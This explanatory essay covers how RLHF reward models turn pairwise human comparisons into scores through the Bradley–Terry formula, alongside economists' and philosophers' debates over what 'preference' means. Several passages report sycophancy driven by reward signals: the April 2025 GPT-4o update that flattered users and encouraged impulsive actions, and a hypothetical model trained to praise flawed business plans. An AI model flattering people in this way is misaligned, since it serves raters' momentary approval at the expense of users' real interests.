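# What human comparison data tells a reward model about preference

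## How does a human comparison become a reward score?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a single number, the score. Developers use the score to train chatbots and other language models, to make high-scoring responses more likely. They fit the scoring rule to records of human choices rather than writing it by hand. In each record, called a pairwise comparison, a person saw two responses to the same prompt and picked one. That person, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, is called an annotator. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

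Researchers usually call the picks "preferences" and describe a reward model as a model of what people prefer. The word is loose, since someone may pick a response because she thinks it is the better answer or because it flattered her. Philosophers and economists disagree about which attitudes count as preferences, but the arithmetic that turns picks into scores is the same whichever attitude led to them.

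### From a prompt to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that good examples are expensive and that politeness, tone or creativity is hard to capture in a single correct response. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so in the next stage developers ask them to compare responses.

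The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is only the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from OpenAI's GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator picked the second, perhaps for its accuracy, caution or length, but we can't tell which from the choice alone.

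*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the full procedure, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, trained them and gave them written instructions. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four responses gave six pairs, and a ranking of nine gave 36. The team then removed a language model's final layer, which outputs words, had the model output a single number instead, and fitted this reward model to the pairs. Finally, they had a language model answer more prompts, scored each answer with the reward model, and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

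The effect was large enough that contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

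Developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. But human comparisons are no longer the only source of pairs. AI systems can also do the comparing, and in mathematics a developer can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI comparisons behind the latest models is unknown.

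### The Bradley–Terry formula and the training loss

To get from picks to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952: the probability of picking one response over another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

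where exp is the exponential function and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In words, each response has a positive weight, the exponential of its score, and A's chance of winning is A's share of the combined weight.

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being picked. If A scores 1.1 higher than B, A has about three times B's weight, since exp(1.1) is about 3. The odds of A being picked are then about three to one, and the predicted pick rate is about 75%. Raising the difference by another 3.5 points, to 4.6, brings the odds to about 99 to one and the predicted rate to about 99%. The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds that A is picked.

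Fitting works in the opposite direction: the developer has the picks and looks for scores that would make them probable. For a comparison in which the annotator chose response c and rejected response r′, the loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r(c) − r(r′))

or, in words, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the pick the annotator actually made. If the model scores A 1.1 above B and the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.29. If she picks B, it is 1.39. With A ahead by 4.6, the two figures are 0.01 and 4.61, so a confident wrong prediction costs a great deal. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the average loss over all the comparisons as small as possible.

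If 100 annotators compare the same pair and 75 pick A, the average loss for that pair is lowest when the model predicts that people pick A 75% of the time. This happens when A's score is log 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. If the difference is any larger, the 25 picks of B add more to the loss than the 75 picks of A take away. In this simple case, the fitted difference depends only on how often people picked A.

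Real datasets seldom contain a hundred picks for one pair. If a pair had only one pick and each response's score could be set independently, the loss would keep falling as the two scores moved apart, without limit. In practice, this is prevented because all responses share one scoring rule. The reward model converts each prompt and response into a long list of numerical features and computes the score from them. Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of the features, fitting amounts to logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) on the feature differences. The score difference for a pair that one annotator saw once therefore depends on thousands of picks that other people made about other responses.

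Developers can check a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher score to the response that an annotator picked. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, fitted reward models to four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the picks of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Two training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's pick roughly as well as a colleague's pick would have. High accuracy is good evidence that the picks follow a pattern, but it doesn't show what attitude lies behind them. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes a particular pattern, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines which scores a dataset yields when picks do not follow it.

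### Why the scores have no zero

Give A a score of 2.1 and B a score of 1.0, and the predicted pick rate for A is 75%. Add 100 to both. The difference is still 1.1 and the rate is still 75%. In the formula, adding a constant k to each score multiplies every weight by exp(k), and that factor cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction:

exp(r(A) + k) / (exp(r(A) + k) + exp(r(B) + k)) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

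In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt, even a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, changes neither the predicted picks nor the language model that would do best in the later stage of training. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that responses written by the labelers averaged zero.

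Comparisons of this kind therefore show only how a response fares against other responses to the same prompt, not whether it is good. If a medical answer scores 5 and a poem scores 2, that doesn't mean the medical answer is better. Both responses in a pair may be wrong; Lambert points out that the chosen one is often just clearer, safer or less incorrect than the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, advises against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility and recommends judging a reward model by its predictions and the behavior it leads to.

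### From scores to behavior

In the last stage the developer trains the language model to score well, but with a brake. Let π stand for the language model in training and π₀ for the same model before this stage began. The aim is to make

average score − β × (divergence of π from π₀)

as large as possible. The divergence is a standard measure of how far the two models' response probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Without the brake, the language model could wander off to strange responses, unlike any that annotators compared, on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

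This aim has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write out. The best π multiplies each response's old probability by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that were equally likely before training and whose scores differ by 1.1. The higher-scoring response ends up about three times as likely as the other if β is 1, and about 60,000 times as likely if β is 0.1. Training only approximates the exact solution, but a three-to-one split among annotators can still lead the model to favor the majority's choice almost every time.

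Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method rewrites the score in terms of the language model's own probabilities and puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. Because it uses the same picks and the same formula, any doubt about what the picks express applies to it too.

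### One click, four readings

For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether a business plan is sound. Response A praises the plan, while response B points out a costly flaw. An annotator enjoys reading A but thinks B is better, and she can choose only one.

Her click could express a *choice disposition*, a tendency to pick one option over another in given circumstances, whatever its mental cause. If she would pick B nine times out of ten on tasks like this one, under the same instructions, she is disposed to pick B.

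It could also express a *momentary urge* to choose an option that the person may not endorse on reflection. She feels such an urge to choose A because of its warm tone. If she had clicked A for that reason, she might have wanted to take the click back a minute later.

*Felt intensity* is how strongly a person feels the difference between two options. She may find A slightly more pleasant than B, or she may be delighted by it. This differs from how sure she is, since she can be certain that she likes A only slightly more. It also differs from how much the difference matters, since she might notice a flaw that could cost the user their savings and feel nothing.

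Finally, the click could express an *evaluative judgment*, a belief that one option is better than another by some standard. This judgment may differ from what the person wants. Our annotator believes B is more helpful to the user, even though she would rather read A.

These readings can overlap, since a recurring urge or judgment may be what gives someone a disposition to choose. But they can also conflict, as in her case, where the urge favors A and the judgment favors B.

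Suppose she clicks B. The dataset gains one entry that records the prompt, B as chosen, and A as rejected. A second annotator clicks B because flattery irritates him, a third because she cares strongly about honest advice, and a fourth, who has no opinion, to get to the next task. All four entries are identical, and each contributes the same term to the loss, −log σ(r(B) − r(A)). Clicks on A also produce identical entries, whether the annotator gave in to the praise or sincerely believes that a new entrepreneur needs encouragement first.

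Some forms collect more than which response the annotator preferred. Lambert reports that early work at Anthropic had annotators mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. To train the reward model, the developers still reduced each rating to which response won.

The difference matters because training pushes the language model towards whatever the label tracked, intended or not. If most annotators choose the response they enjoy more, praise for business plans earns the higher score, and the trained model will praise plans even when they are flawed. If they choose the one they judge more useful to the user, the trained model will look for flaws. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that in 2026 OpenAI traced frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins in its models' answers to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally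 favored creature metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nothing published ties that signal to human comparisons, but the case shows how training can push a model towards something the reward favored by accident.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within three days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Those clicks rate one response at a time instead of comparing two, and OpenAI did not isolate their effect, but it concluded that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers had said the model's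 behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

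## What do philosophers and economists mean by a preference?

In everyday speech, someone who prefers coffee to tea likes coffee more. Economists and philosophers need a more exact meaning, and they have disagreed about it for about a century. Some use "preference" for a pattern in what a person chooses. Others use it for the state of mind that leads to the choice, and economists have also often used it for what makes a person better off. A record of clicks describes preferences, at least in part, if they are patterns in choice, but it is only evidence of them if they are states of mind, and that evidence may mislead.

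### Revealed preference

Early economists explained purchases by utility, which they understood as pleasure, but they had no accepted way to measure it. Vilfredo Pareto and John Hicks then showed that a theory of consumer demand needs only each buyer's ranking of the goods on offer, not amounts of pleasure. Paul Samuelson wanted to remove this hidden ranking too. In a 1938 article quoted in Guala's *Preferences* (2019), he proposed to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and start from choices alone.

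Samuelson's main assumption was a rule of consistency, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she won't buy the other basket on a day when she can still afford the first. From this, Samuelson derived most of the standard theory of demand. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest in 1950 by adding a further restriction on choices. It also recounts how Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a utility function, which gives each option a number, can be constructed from a finite list of choices. Samuelson had set out to get rid of utility, but the work he began produced tools for calculating it. Economists now use these tools to predict choices among options they haven't yet seen people face, much as developers use a reward model to score responses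 that no annotator has compared.

The phrase "revealed preference" can refer to a rule about evidence or to a claim about what preferences are, a distinction Dietrich and List (2016) draw in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. An economist may use only choices as evidence and still think they are evidence of something else, just as archaeologists use pots and other remains to develop theories about how people lived. The bolder claim is that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice, and philosophers who criticize revealed preference theory usually have this claim in mind. Historians disagree about whether Samuelson himself believed it. He introduced the word "revealed" only in 1948, and the word suggests that a choice shows something other than itself.

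### Choosing and being better off

In 1977 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen complained that economists used "preference" in two senses. When they said that a person prefers x to y, they sometimes meant that she chooses x and sometimes that she is better off with x. The two senses are easy to confuse. Econlib's short biography *Paul Anthony Samuelson* describes the aim of revealed preference as telling from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Choices can show this only if people choose what is best for them.

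Sen thought economists asked too much of a single preference ranking. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he lists four things they expected it to do: reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, sum up her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually does. A person with no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". Most people do use them. For example, a woman may spend the evening with a sick neighbor because she thinks she ought to, while expecting to enjoy it less than an evening at home.

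Sen's remedy was to keep several concepts of preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that economists need only one, and that it is neither of Sen's two. He points out that people can prefer something without expecting to benefit from it. A voter, for example, can want one party to win the Senate and know that the result will make no difference to her own life. *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Decancq's (2013) review of the book, mentions a similar case that Hausman takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. I may want a sick stranger to recover, but it is hard to see how the recovery makes my life go better.

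Hausman allows that people's preferences can be evidence of what is good for them if they are well informed and thinking of their own interests. Both conditions matter for the claim that a chatbot trained on users' picks will benefit those users. Even if the picks record what users prefer, the users may be mistaken about what would help them or care about something other than their own interests.

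### Hausman's five conditions

Economists use preferences to explain and predict choices, and in doing so they rely on certain assumptions. Hausman asks what preferences would have to be for those assumptions to be even roughly true. In the table, to "weakly prefer" x to y means to prefer x or be indifferent between them.

| Condition | What it requires | How real people fall short |
|---|---|---|
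| Completeness | Of any two options, the person weakly prefers at least one to the other. | Nobody can compare everything. |
| Transitivity | If she weakly prefers x to y and y to z, she weakly prefers x to z. | Rankings of many options are rarely consistent throughout. |
| Context independence | Her ranking of x and y does not depend on the setting or on what else is available. | Context often changes rankings. |
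| Stability | Her ranking stays largely the same over the period under study. | In unsettled times rankings can change quickly. |
| Choice determination | Among the options that she knows are open to her, she never picks one while preferring another. | People often settle for an option that is good enough. |

Economists usually state only completeness and transitivity as axioms, but Hausman argues that economists depend on all five conditions. The conditions describe an idealized chooser, and a ranking that breaks some of them can still be a preference ranking. In simple cases the conditions may hold approximately. For example, someone choosing from a short list of cars may well have a complete and stable ranking of them for as long as it takes to decide.

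Hausman argues that choice determination implies that preferences are *total*. If a person's preferences, beliefs and constraints together determine what she chooses, then her preferences must reflect everything else that affects the choice. Suppose that Jill refuses to buy the cheapest shirt because she objects to how the factory treats its workers. A ranking based only on price and style would wrongly imply that she buys it, so her preference ranking must also include her moral objection.

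Preferences are also *comparative*. A person can want coffee and want tea, but to prefer coffee is to rank it above tea. If her ranking is complete and transitive, and meets some technical conditions, mathematicians can represent it with a utility function u such that

u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when she weakly prefers x to y.

Any other function that keeps the same order represents the ranking equally well. If 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking of three drinks, so do 900, 5 and 0. Utility in this sense is a way of writing down a ranking, and Hausman stresses that it is not a good that people pursue. A reward model's scores carry more information than a ranking, because under the Bradley–Terry formula 900, 5 and 0 would predict very different choice probabilities from 3, 2 and 1.

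Finally, preferences are *subjective*, because a person ranks the options as she understands them. An annotator who wrongly believes that the figures in a response are correct will rank the response as if they were.

Context independence makes it hard to say exactly what people rank. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much he ate at dinner, whether he is on a diet, and whether the ice cream is likely to drip on his suit. So, strictly speaking, he has no context-independent preference between one scoop and two. He could have such a preference only between complete states of the world that are identical except for the number of scoops. Nobody could rank all such states, and Hausman treats the requirement as an idealization. The idealization does little harm when the circumstances that matter to Jack stay the same from one choice to the next.

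Hausman calls a preference a total subjective comparative evaluation, or total comparative evaluation for short. It is a person's ranking of alternatives by everything she finds relevant to the choice.

### Outcomes nobody chose and beliefs that were false

People have preferences about many things they cannot choose. Suppose Ann decides whether to lend Ben some money, and Ben then decides whether to repay her. Ann never chooses between getting the money back and losing it. If her preferences were only patterns in her choices, she would have no preference between those outcomes, and it would be hard to explain why her trust in Ben affects whether she lends. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, gives every player a utility for every outcome, including outcomes that only another player can bring about. Hausman concludes that on the revealed preference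 view, economists could not define a game.

Elections raise the same problem. A voter chooses how to mark her ballot, but everyone's ballots together decide who wins. Her vote in the last election helps predict her next one only to the extent that it is evidence of which people and policies she favors.

Hausman's other main argument concerns false beliefs. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, but she is alive. In a passage that Decancq quotes, Hausman says that Romeo's actual options were death and eloping with Juliet, and that he chose death. If choice defined preference, he would have preferred death to a life with her.

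In an example from Guala, Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better than Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to the Bella Napoli because he believes the Vesuvio is closed. Vincent believes both are open and goes to the Bella Napoli because he likes it better. A record of where the two men ate would contain the same entry for each.

One could try to repair the theory by also recording what each man believed. Guala objects that this brings back the hidden mental states that strict behaviorists wanted to remove. They also can't infer the beliefs from behavior alone. Unless we already know that Tony prefers the Vesuvio, his dinner at the Bella Napoli doesn't suggest that he thinks the Vesuvio is closed.

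The economist Decancq doubts that the problem matters much in practice, since most empirical studies deal with situations in which beliefs stay fixed. His doubt may be reasonable for someone buying the same groceries every week, but it is less so for annotators, who often compare answers on subjects they know little about.

Another objection is that if "David preferred x" means only that David chose x, it cannot explain why he chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that such objections rest on a view of explanation that a revealed preference theorist should reject. Vredenburgh recommends the view that theories explain by unifying phenomena. A utility function that fits hundreds of David's purchases could then help to explain one of them by showing that it fits the same pattern as the rest, even if the function doesn't describe what caused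 it.

### Thoma's defense of revealed preference

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists have to take account of people's beliefs, but argues that they need to do so only when describing a person's options. On this approach, Tony had only one option, because he thought only one restaurant was open, while Vincent had two. A preference is still just what the person does or would choose among the options described this way.

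Beck sets out Thoma's two rules for describing a person's options. The description should agree with what the person believes about her available actions and their consequences, so long as those beliefs are consistent with each other. It should also include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it to be present or absent. An advantage of this approach is that economists can leave open how people make decisions, without waiting for psychologists to settle the question, and can apply the same theory to agents who decide in very different ways.

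Hausman replies that Thoma gives up the main advantage of working with choices, which is that anyone can observe them. On Thoma's account, Tony and Vincent made different choices, but someone who watched them both walk into the Bella Napoli could not tell that the choices differed.

He also asks what "does or would choose" means. Hausman has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, so his past choices don't show which he prefers. Saying that he *would* choose the toast means that he is now disposed to choose it if he believes both are available. Hausman thinks that a disposition that depends on a belief in this way is already a mental preference. This second reply is weaker, since Thoma could agree that people have such dispositions and decline to say what they consist of.

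Beck objects to the rule that a description of an option should include exactly those features that would change the person's choice. The natural reason for this rule is that the person cares about those features. If so, economists have to find out what motivates people in order to describe their options, which Thoma's approach was supposed to make unnecessary. A defender could answer that economists can discover the relevant features by changing one at a time and watching what people choose, but they would still need to know which changes people had noticed.

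In a separate paper, Thoma argues that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be mental states. For example, a woman might drink coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist must distinguish coffee on an ordinary day from coffee before a meeting. The woman probably doesn't have this distinction in mind on the ordinary day, when she simply feels like coffee.

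Hausman answers that choices are no more detailed than mental preferences. Someone who had observed her for months, and knew about the meetings, would still be surprised when she drank tea because of a sore throat. Beck suggests that her preference could be the whole process that leads to coffee on some days and tea on others, even if she is aware of only part of it. An economist who had seen her only on mornings without meetings could conclude that she ranks coffee above tea, which would fit every recorded choice but still be wrong. A reward model fitted to choices from one kind of task could be wrong in the same way on another.

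### Mental states or dispositions?

Behaviorists hold that talk of preferences and beliefs only redescribes what people do, while mentalists hold that these are real states that help cause what people do. Dietrich and List defend mentalism by analogy with physics. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories cannot do without them. The best theories of economic decisions likewise cannot do without preferences and beliefs, so Dietrich and List argue that, if economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally accept that these are real too. They do not conclude that economists should study brains instead. In their view, a state is mental because of the role it plays, and the role of a preference is to motivate action.

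Dietrich and List use an example of Sen's to show that the dispute has practical consequences. A polite dinner guest, offered a large, a medium and a small apple, takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left to choose from, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone can fit both choices, because he chose the medium apple over the small one the first time and the small over the medium the second. He may be following a rule of politeness, seeking his host's approval, or ranking each apple together with the situation in which he takes it, and each of these would lead to the same two choices. Dietrich and List argue that one of the explanations can still be right, and that an economist could look for it by asking him or by observing what he does in other situations.

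Their main argument supports the reality of preferences because the best accounts of economic choice so far include them. It would support treating a reward model's scores as something in an annotator's mind only if the Bradley–Terry model were also the best account of how annotators choose, but developers adopt that model largely because it is convenient.

Guala, who rejects both behaviorism and mentalism, takes a preference to be a disposition to choose, given certain beliefs. The disposition can have different causes in different cases. We can know that Tony avoids pepperoni pizza without knowing why, just as we can know that salt dissolves in water without knowing any chemistry. After the pizza made him ill, Tony refused it three times, first because his stomach turned, then because he remembered being ill and decided against it, and finally out of habit. He had the same preference each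 time, though his refusals had different causes.

In people, the causes are usually psychological. But economists also attribute preferences to households and committees, and biologists attribute them to animals. Laboratory mice that have to work for different kinds of water follow a regular demand curve, and hermit crabs given an electric shock are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one.

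Guala's most telling example is a hiring committee with three members. One ranks the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown, another ranks them Brown, Smith, Jones, and the third ranks them Jones, Brown, Smith. When the committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences form a circle, although each member's ranking is transitive. A single person's preferences can also form a circle, for example if they always choose whichever of two cars is better on most of comfort, speed and price. We need psychology to understand the car buyer's circle because it results from a mental shortcut, while the committee's results from the voting rule.

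A pool of annotators can behave like that committee. Suppose they divide evenly among those three rankings, applied to three responses, and compare every pair equally often. Two thirds will pick the first response over the second, two thirds the second over the third, and two thirds the third over the first. The Bradley–Terry model's best fit to these picks gives all three responses the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair, even though none of the annotators is indifferent.

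In response to Guala's criticism, Hausman agrees that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that his own account covers only human preferences. That account can therefore still apply to each annotator, but not to whatever a reward model learns about a group of them.

### Does economics need a definition at all?

Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that economists can leave the meaning of "preference" to the formal conditions and to how they use the word when they explain and predict. Angner accepts that Hausman has described a useful model of the theory, but denies that this is what economists mean, or should mean, by the word.

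Angner also objects that Hausman's account requires an implausible psychology. To arrive at a complete and transitive ranking, people would have to weigh every consideration that bears on every option, and cognitive science gives little reason to think they do. Hausman replies that nobody could do this and that economists need no theory of how people form their rankings. He admits that some of his wording invited the misreading. He now explains that by calling preferences evaluations, he means only that they are rankings that influence choice. Where the rankings come from and how much thought went into them are separate questions.

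Angner also points out that leading postwar economists refused to say anything about the mental side of preference. Hausman agrees that they refused, but thinks they were wrong about their own work, which depends on treating preferences as subjective.

After these replies, the two seem to disagree mostly about whether a definition is worth having. Economists who study markets may not need one. A definition is more useful for deciding whether an annotator who gave in to flattery has expressed a preference, since the formal conditions alone do not settle that.

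### Whims count, single criteria do not

On Hausman's account, a person's total ranking of the options counts as a preference even if she hasn't considered it carefully. "Total" is the opposite of "partial" here. Her ranking may rest partly on a whim or overlook something important, and she may abandon it as soon as she thinks about it. Some philosophers care more about the preferences people would have if they were well informed and had reflected, but those may differ from the preferences people actually have.

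So an urge that affects a choice is part of the total evaluation. The annotator enjoys the response that praises the business plan but thinks the one that points out the flaw is better. If the praise leads her to click the first response, and she understands what both responses say and what her click does, she prefers it in Hausman's sense at that moment. She may wish that flattery had no effect on her, but that wish counts toward her ranking only as far as it affects what she clicks.

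Most people use the word more narrowly. A woman who keeps a promise to visit her uncle may say that she would have preferred to go to the cinema, meaning that she acted against her preference because she felt obliged to. In Hausman's sense she preferred the visit, because the promise was one of the considerations behind her ranking. He concedes that the concept departs from ordinary usage and is poorly suited to understanding how people deliberate. Beck adds that if people almost by definition choose what they prefer, citing a preference explains very little about any single choice. It explains more about a large set of choices, because one ranking has to fit them all.

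A ranking by a single criterion is only a partial evaluation. Jill might rank some options by how much she would enjoy them, or by how much they would help her uncle. Unless that criterion is all that matters to her, the ranking may differ from her total ranking, so Hausman would not call it a preference.

Many annotation tasks require this kind of ranking. Suppose a developer asks which of two responses is more accurate, and an annotator truthfully picks B. She might still prefer A all things considered, because it is almost as accurate and much easier to understand. Her choice shows that she believes B is more accurate and that she would rather follow the instructions than ignore them. The dataset will still list B as the preferred response.

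## Do comparisons record a disposition to choose?

Of the four readings, the view that comparisons record a disposition to choose assumes the least about the annotator, because the disposition can have any mental cause. It is also the closest to the mathematics, since the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that an option is chosen and has no term for pleasure or judgment. But an annotator's tendencies may not follow the formula, and the scores may describe tendencies that neither she nor any other annotator has.

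### Where the hidden scores come from

The idea that pick rates reveal hidden scores is older than machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that each option sets off an inner response that varies from moment to moment, and that people choose the option whose response happens to be stronger. A person picks A over B when

u(A) + noise for A > u(B) + noise for B

where u(A) and u(B) are fixed values. Economists call this a random utility model. When the two values are far apart, the noise seldom reverses their order and the person nearly always picks the same option. When they are close, it often does, and the picks approach an even split. Someone who only counts the picks can therefore work back to the distance between u(A) and u(B).

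In 1959 R. Duncan Luce reached much the same place without assuming any inner process. His choice axiom restricts only observable choices. Suppose a café sells tea, coffee and several cold drinks. The axiom requires the chance that a customer orders tea to equal the chance that she orders some hot drink, multiplied by the chance that she would order tea if the café sold only hot drinks. The odds of tea against coffee then stay the same whatever else is on the menu. If choices from every menu obey the axiom, and every option has some chance, then each option has a positive weight v, and

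P(tea) = v(tea) / (sum of v over everything on the menu).

With two options on the menu this is the Bradley–Terry formula, where v is the exponential of the score.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, explains that Thurstone's model and Luce's axiom allow exactly the same choice probabilities if the noise follows a lopsided curve called the double exponential distribution. Yellott also proved that some other noise distributions do this for pairs, but only the double exponential does it for choices among three or more options. So we could learn little about what goes on in an annotator's head from even a perfect fit to pairwise picks. This is no problem for the dispositional reading, which makes no claim about what goes on there.

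Pairwise comparisons cannot test Luce's axiom directly. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out that the test for pairs is a product rule. For any three responses, the pick rates for A over B, B over C and C over A must have the same product as the rates for the opposite picks. If people pick A over B at odds of three to one, and B over C at two to one, they must pick A over C at six to one, or about 86% of the time. A dataset with only two responses to each prompt has no sets of three to compare, so its pick rates cannot violate the rule, however the annotators choose.

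People often break the rule in the loops that researchers have collected. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells L. J. Savage's story about a child who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child would pick it over the plain bicycle at once, but still cannot decide between it and the pony. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split between the plain bicycle and the pony means they have equal scores, so the bicycle with the bell should beat the pony as reliably as it beats the plain bicycle.

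In 1969, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. Two of the rectangles had equal areas, and the inmates picked each half the time when comparing them. A third was slightly larger. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, but it was harder to see when the shapes differed. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon study a formula that is more flexible than one based on the score difference alone, because it divides that difference by a measure of how unlike the two options are. An annotator may likewise always notice a wrong date in one of two nearly identical answers, yet waver between an essay and a table that differ just as much in quality. A pick rate near 50% can mean that two responses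 are about equally good or that they are hard to compare.

### What a dataset encodes

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* starts from the records themselves and makes no assumption about hidden scores. Its central object is the conditional preference distribution, which is the win rate for each pair of responses to a given prompt:

ω(A over B) = (records with A chosen, B rejected) / (all records that compare A and B)

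The win rate exists whether or not any scores could reproduce it.

The paper proves that the average Bradley–Terry loss is a constant that does not depend on the scores, plus the average divergence between the actual and predicted win rates. This divergence is the extra loss from predicting the wrong rate, and it is the only part that training can reduce. If some set of scores can reproduce every win rate, the best fit reproduces them all. Otherwise, the best fit is the Bradley–Terry distribution closest to the data, and more data will not remove the remaining error. In a simulation with win rates that fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the average error in the predicted rates fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. With win rates that no scores could reproduce, it fell only from 10.2 to 6.6.

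Scores can fit the win rates if and only if drawing the winner and the loser independently, from two separate pools of responses to the prompt, could produce the same win rates. A dataset probably violates this condition if someone wrote each chosen response by editing the rejected one. The two responses are then alike except for the improvement, like the two bicycles.

Two other quantities also affect how quickly training finds the right order. The *margin* is the score difference between two responses. When it is small, a slight error in the fitted scores can reverse their order. *Connectivity* measures how well the comparisons determine score differences for the pairs the developer will rely on. If annotators compare recipes with recipes and poems with poems, their choices give little evidence about how to rank two legal letters. Connectivity matters for the dispositional reading because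 a disposition covers what people would pick even between responses that nobody has compared.

The same paper fitted simple reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly. The one trained on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, got 74% right. Its margins were nearly as large, but its connectivity to the test pairs was about a third as high. The correct answers came from another reward model, so the percentages measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

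### A cycle that no scores can fit

Suppose an annotator picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. Perhaps A is shorter than B, B is more accurate than C, C is friendlier than A, and she tends to go by whichever difference stands out. She has a clear disposition for each pair. For a reward model's scores to match these rates, A would have to score 0.85 (the natural log of 7/3) above B, B 0.85 above C, and C 0.85 above A. No three numbers can do this, because the differences around a loop always add up to zero.

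If she compares each pair equally often, the model fits best when all three responses have the same score. Raising A's score would improve the prediction for A against B but worsen the prediction for C against A by at least as much. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong for all three. Its average loss is 0.69 per comparison, while predicting each pair's actual win rate would give 0.61.

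At least some of the cycle here must come from inconsistency within individuals, unlike the cycle in the hiring committee described earlier, where each member had a consistent ranking. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three picks (A over B, B over C, C over A), so for any mixture of consistent rankings the three rates add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 210%.

When no scores fit the annotator's choices exactly, the best fit also depends on how often the developer asks about each pair. If her dispositions stay the same but she compares A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the best fit puts A about 0.71 above B, with C halfway between. It then predicts that she picks A over C 59% of the time, though she actually picks C 70% of the time.

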